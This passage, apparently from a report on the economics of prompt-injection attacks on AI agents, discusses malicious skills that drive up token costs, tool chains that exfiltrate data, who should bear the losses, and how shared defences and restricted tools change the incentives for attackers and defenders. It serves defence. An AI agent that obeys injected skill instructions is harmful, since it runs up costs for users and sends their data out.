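Limits on tokens or tool calls cap the loss. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack usually still worked under such limits and used as much of the allowance as it could. A tight limit for each tool therefore helps more than a generous one for the whole session. If a tool's requests normally cost two cents each, a ten-cent limit caps the cost of 10,000 attacks at $1,000. However, the harness will also cut off any legitimate request that needs more.

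### Who bears the loss

The malicious skill's publisher writes the instructions, the user pays for the tokens, and the model's provider earns more from the attack than from a normal request. The provider therefore has no reason to stop such attacks based on token revenue alone, but it has other reasons, such as keeping customers and saving computing capacity.

The economist Hal Varian argued in 2000 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. Ross Anderson developed the point in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), using disputed cash machine withdrawals as an example. American banks had to refund customers unless they could show that the customer was wrong. British banks became careless because they could leave the customer to prove the error. American banks had less fraud and spent less on security, because the people who decided how to spend the money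 also paid for the failures.

For agents, the party best placed to act depends on the flaw. A tool supplier can restrict which commands or addresses the tool accepts. A model provider can train the model to resist manipulation. Only the company that deploys the agent knows which tools it has combined and what data they can reach. If the deployer has to pay for everything, suppliers have little reason to fix their tools, but a supplier can't reasonably take responsibility for every tool that a customer might connect to its own.

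Suppose a flaw in a tool costs each of 1,000 companies $100, and the supplier could fix it for $5,000. The fix would prevent $100,000 in losses, but no single company would pay more than $100 for it. A supplier that bears 2% of the losses would save only $2,000 by fixing the flaw, so it has no financial reason to act. If it bears more than 5%, the fix saves it more than it spends. Contracts or marketplace rules could create that incentive without making the supplier liable for all the losses.

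### Sharing the cost of defence

A defence that many companies share can cost each of them very little. If a policy engine costs $50,000 to develop and maintain, a company that builds its own pays the full amount, while 1,000 companies that split the cost of one engine equally pay $50 each. Each company still has to label its own data and decide which tools may send it out. If that local work costs $2,000, sharing reduces a company's total from $52,000 to $2,050.

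Defenders can also make repairs that each block many attacks. Wu and colleagues recommend restricting the tool at the end of a dangerous chain. For example, a command tool could accept only values that fill in a fixed template, and a network tool could contact only approved sites. The applications they studied averaged ten tools at the ends of 119 candidate chains, so a developer has far fewer tools to restrict than chains to block. If the supplier makes the change, everyone who installs the update benefits.

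Attackers also spread their fixed costs across victims. An attack that costs $10,000 to develop and earns $20 per victim becomes profitable after 500 victims. If a shared defence blocks it everywhere after the first 50 victims, the attacker loses $9,000. Sharing therefore favours the defender only if updates reach most potential victims before the attacker recovers the development cost.

Guo and colleagues recommend giving defenders early access to new AI models, so that they can search for flaws and distribute repairs before attackers have the same tools.

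A shared engine is also a more valuable target. Bypassing one company's private rules may earn an attacker $20, but bypassing an engine shared by 1,000 companies could earn $20 from each. The engine's maintainers should therefore spend more on testing than any single user would, and users should keep some protection that doesn't depend on it, such as a limit on what each agent can spend or send.
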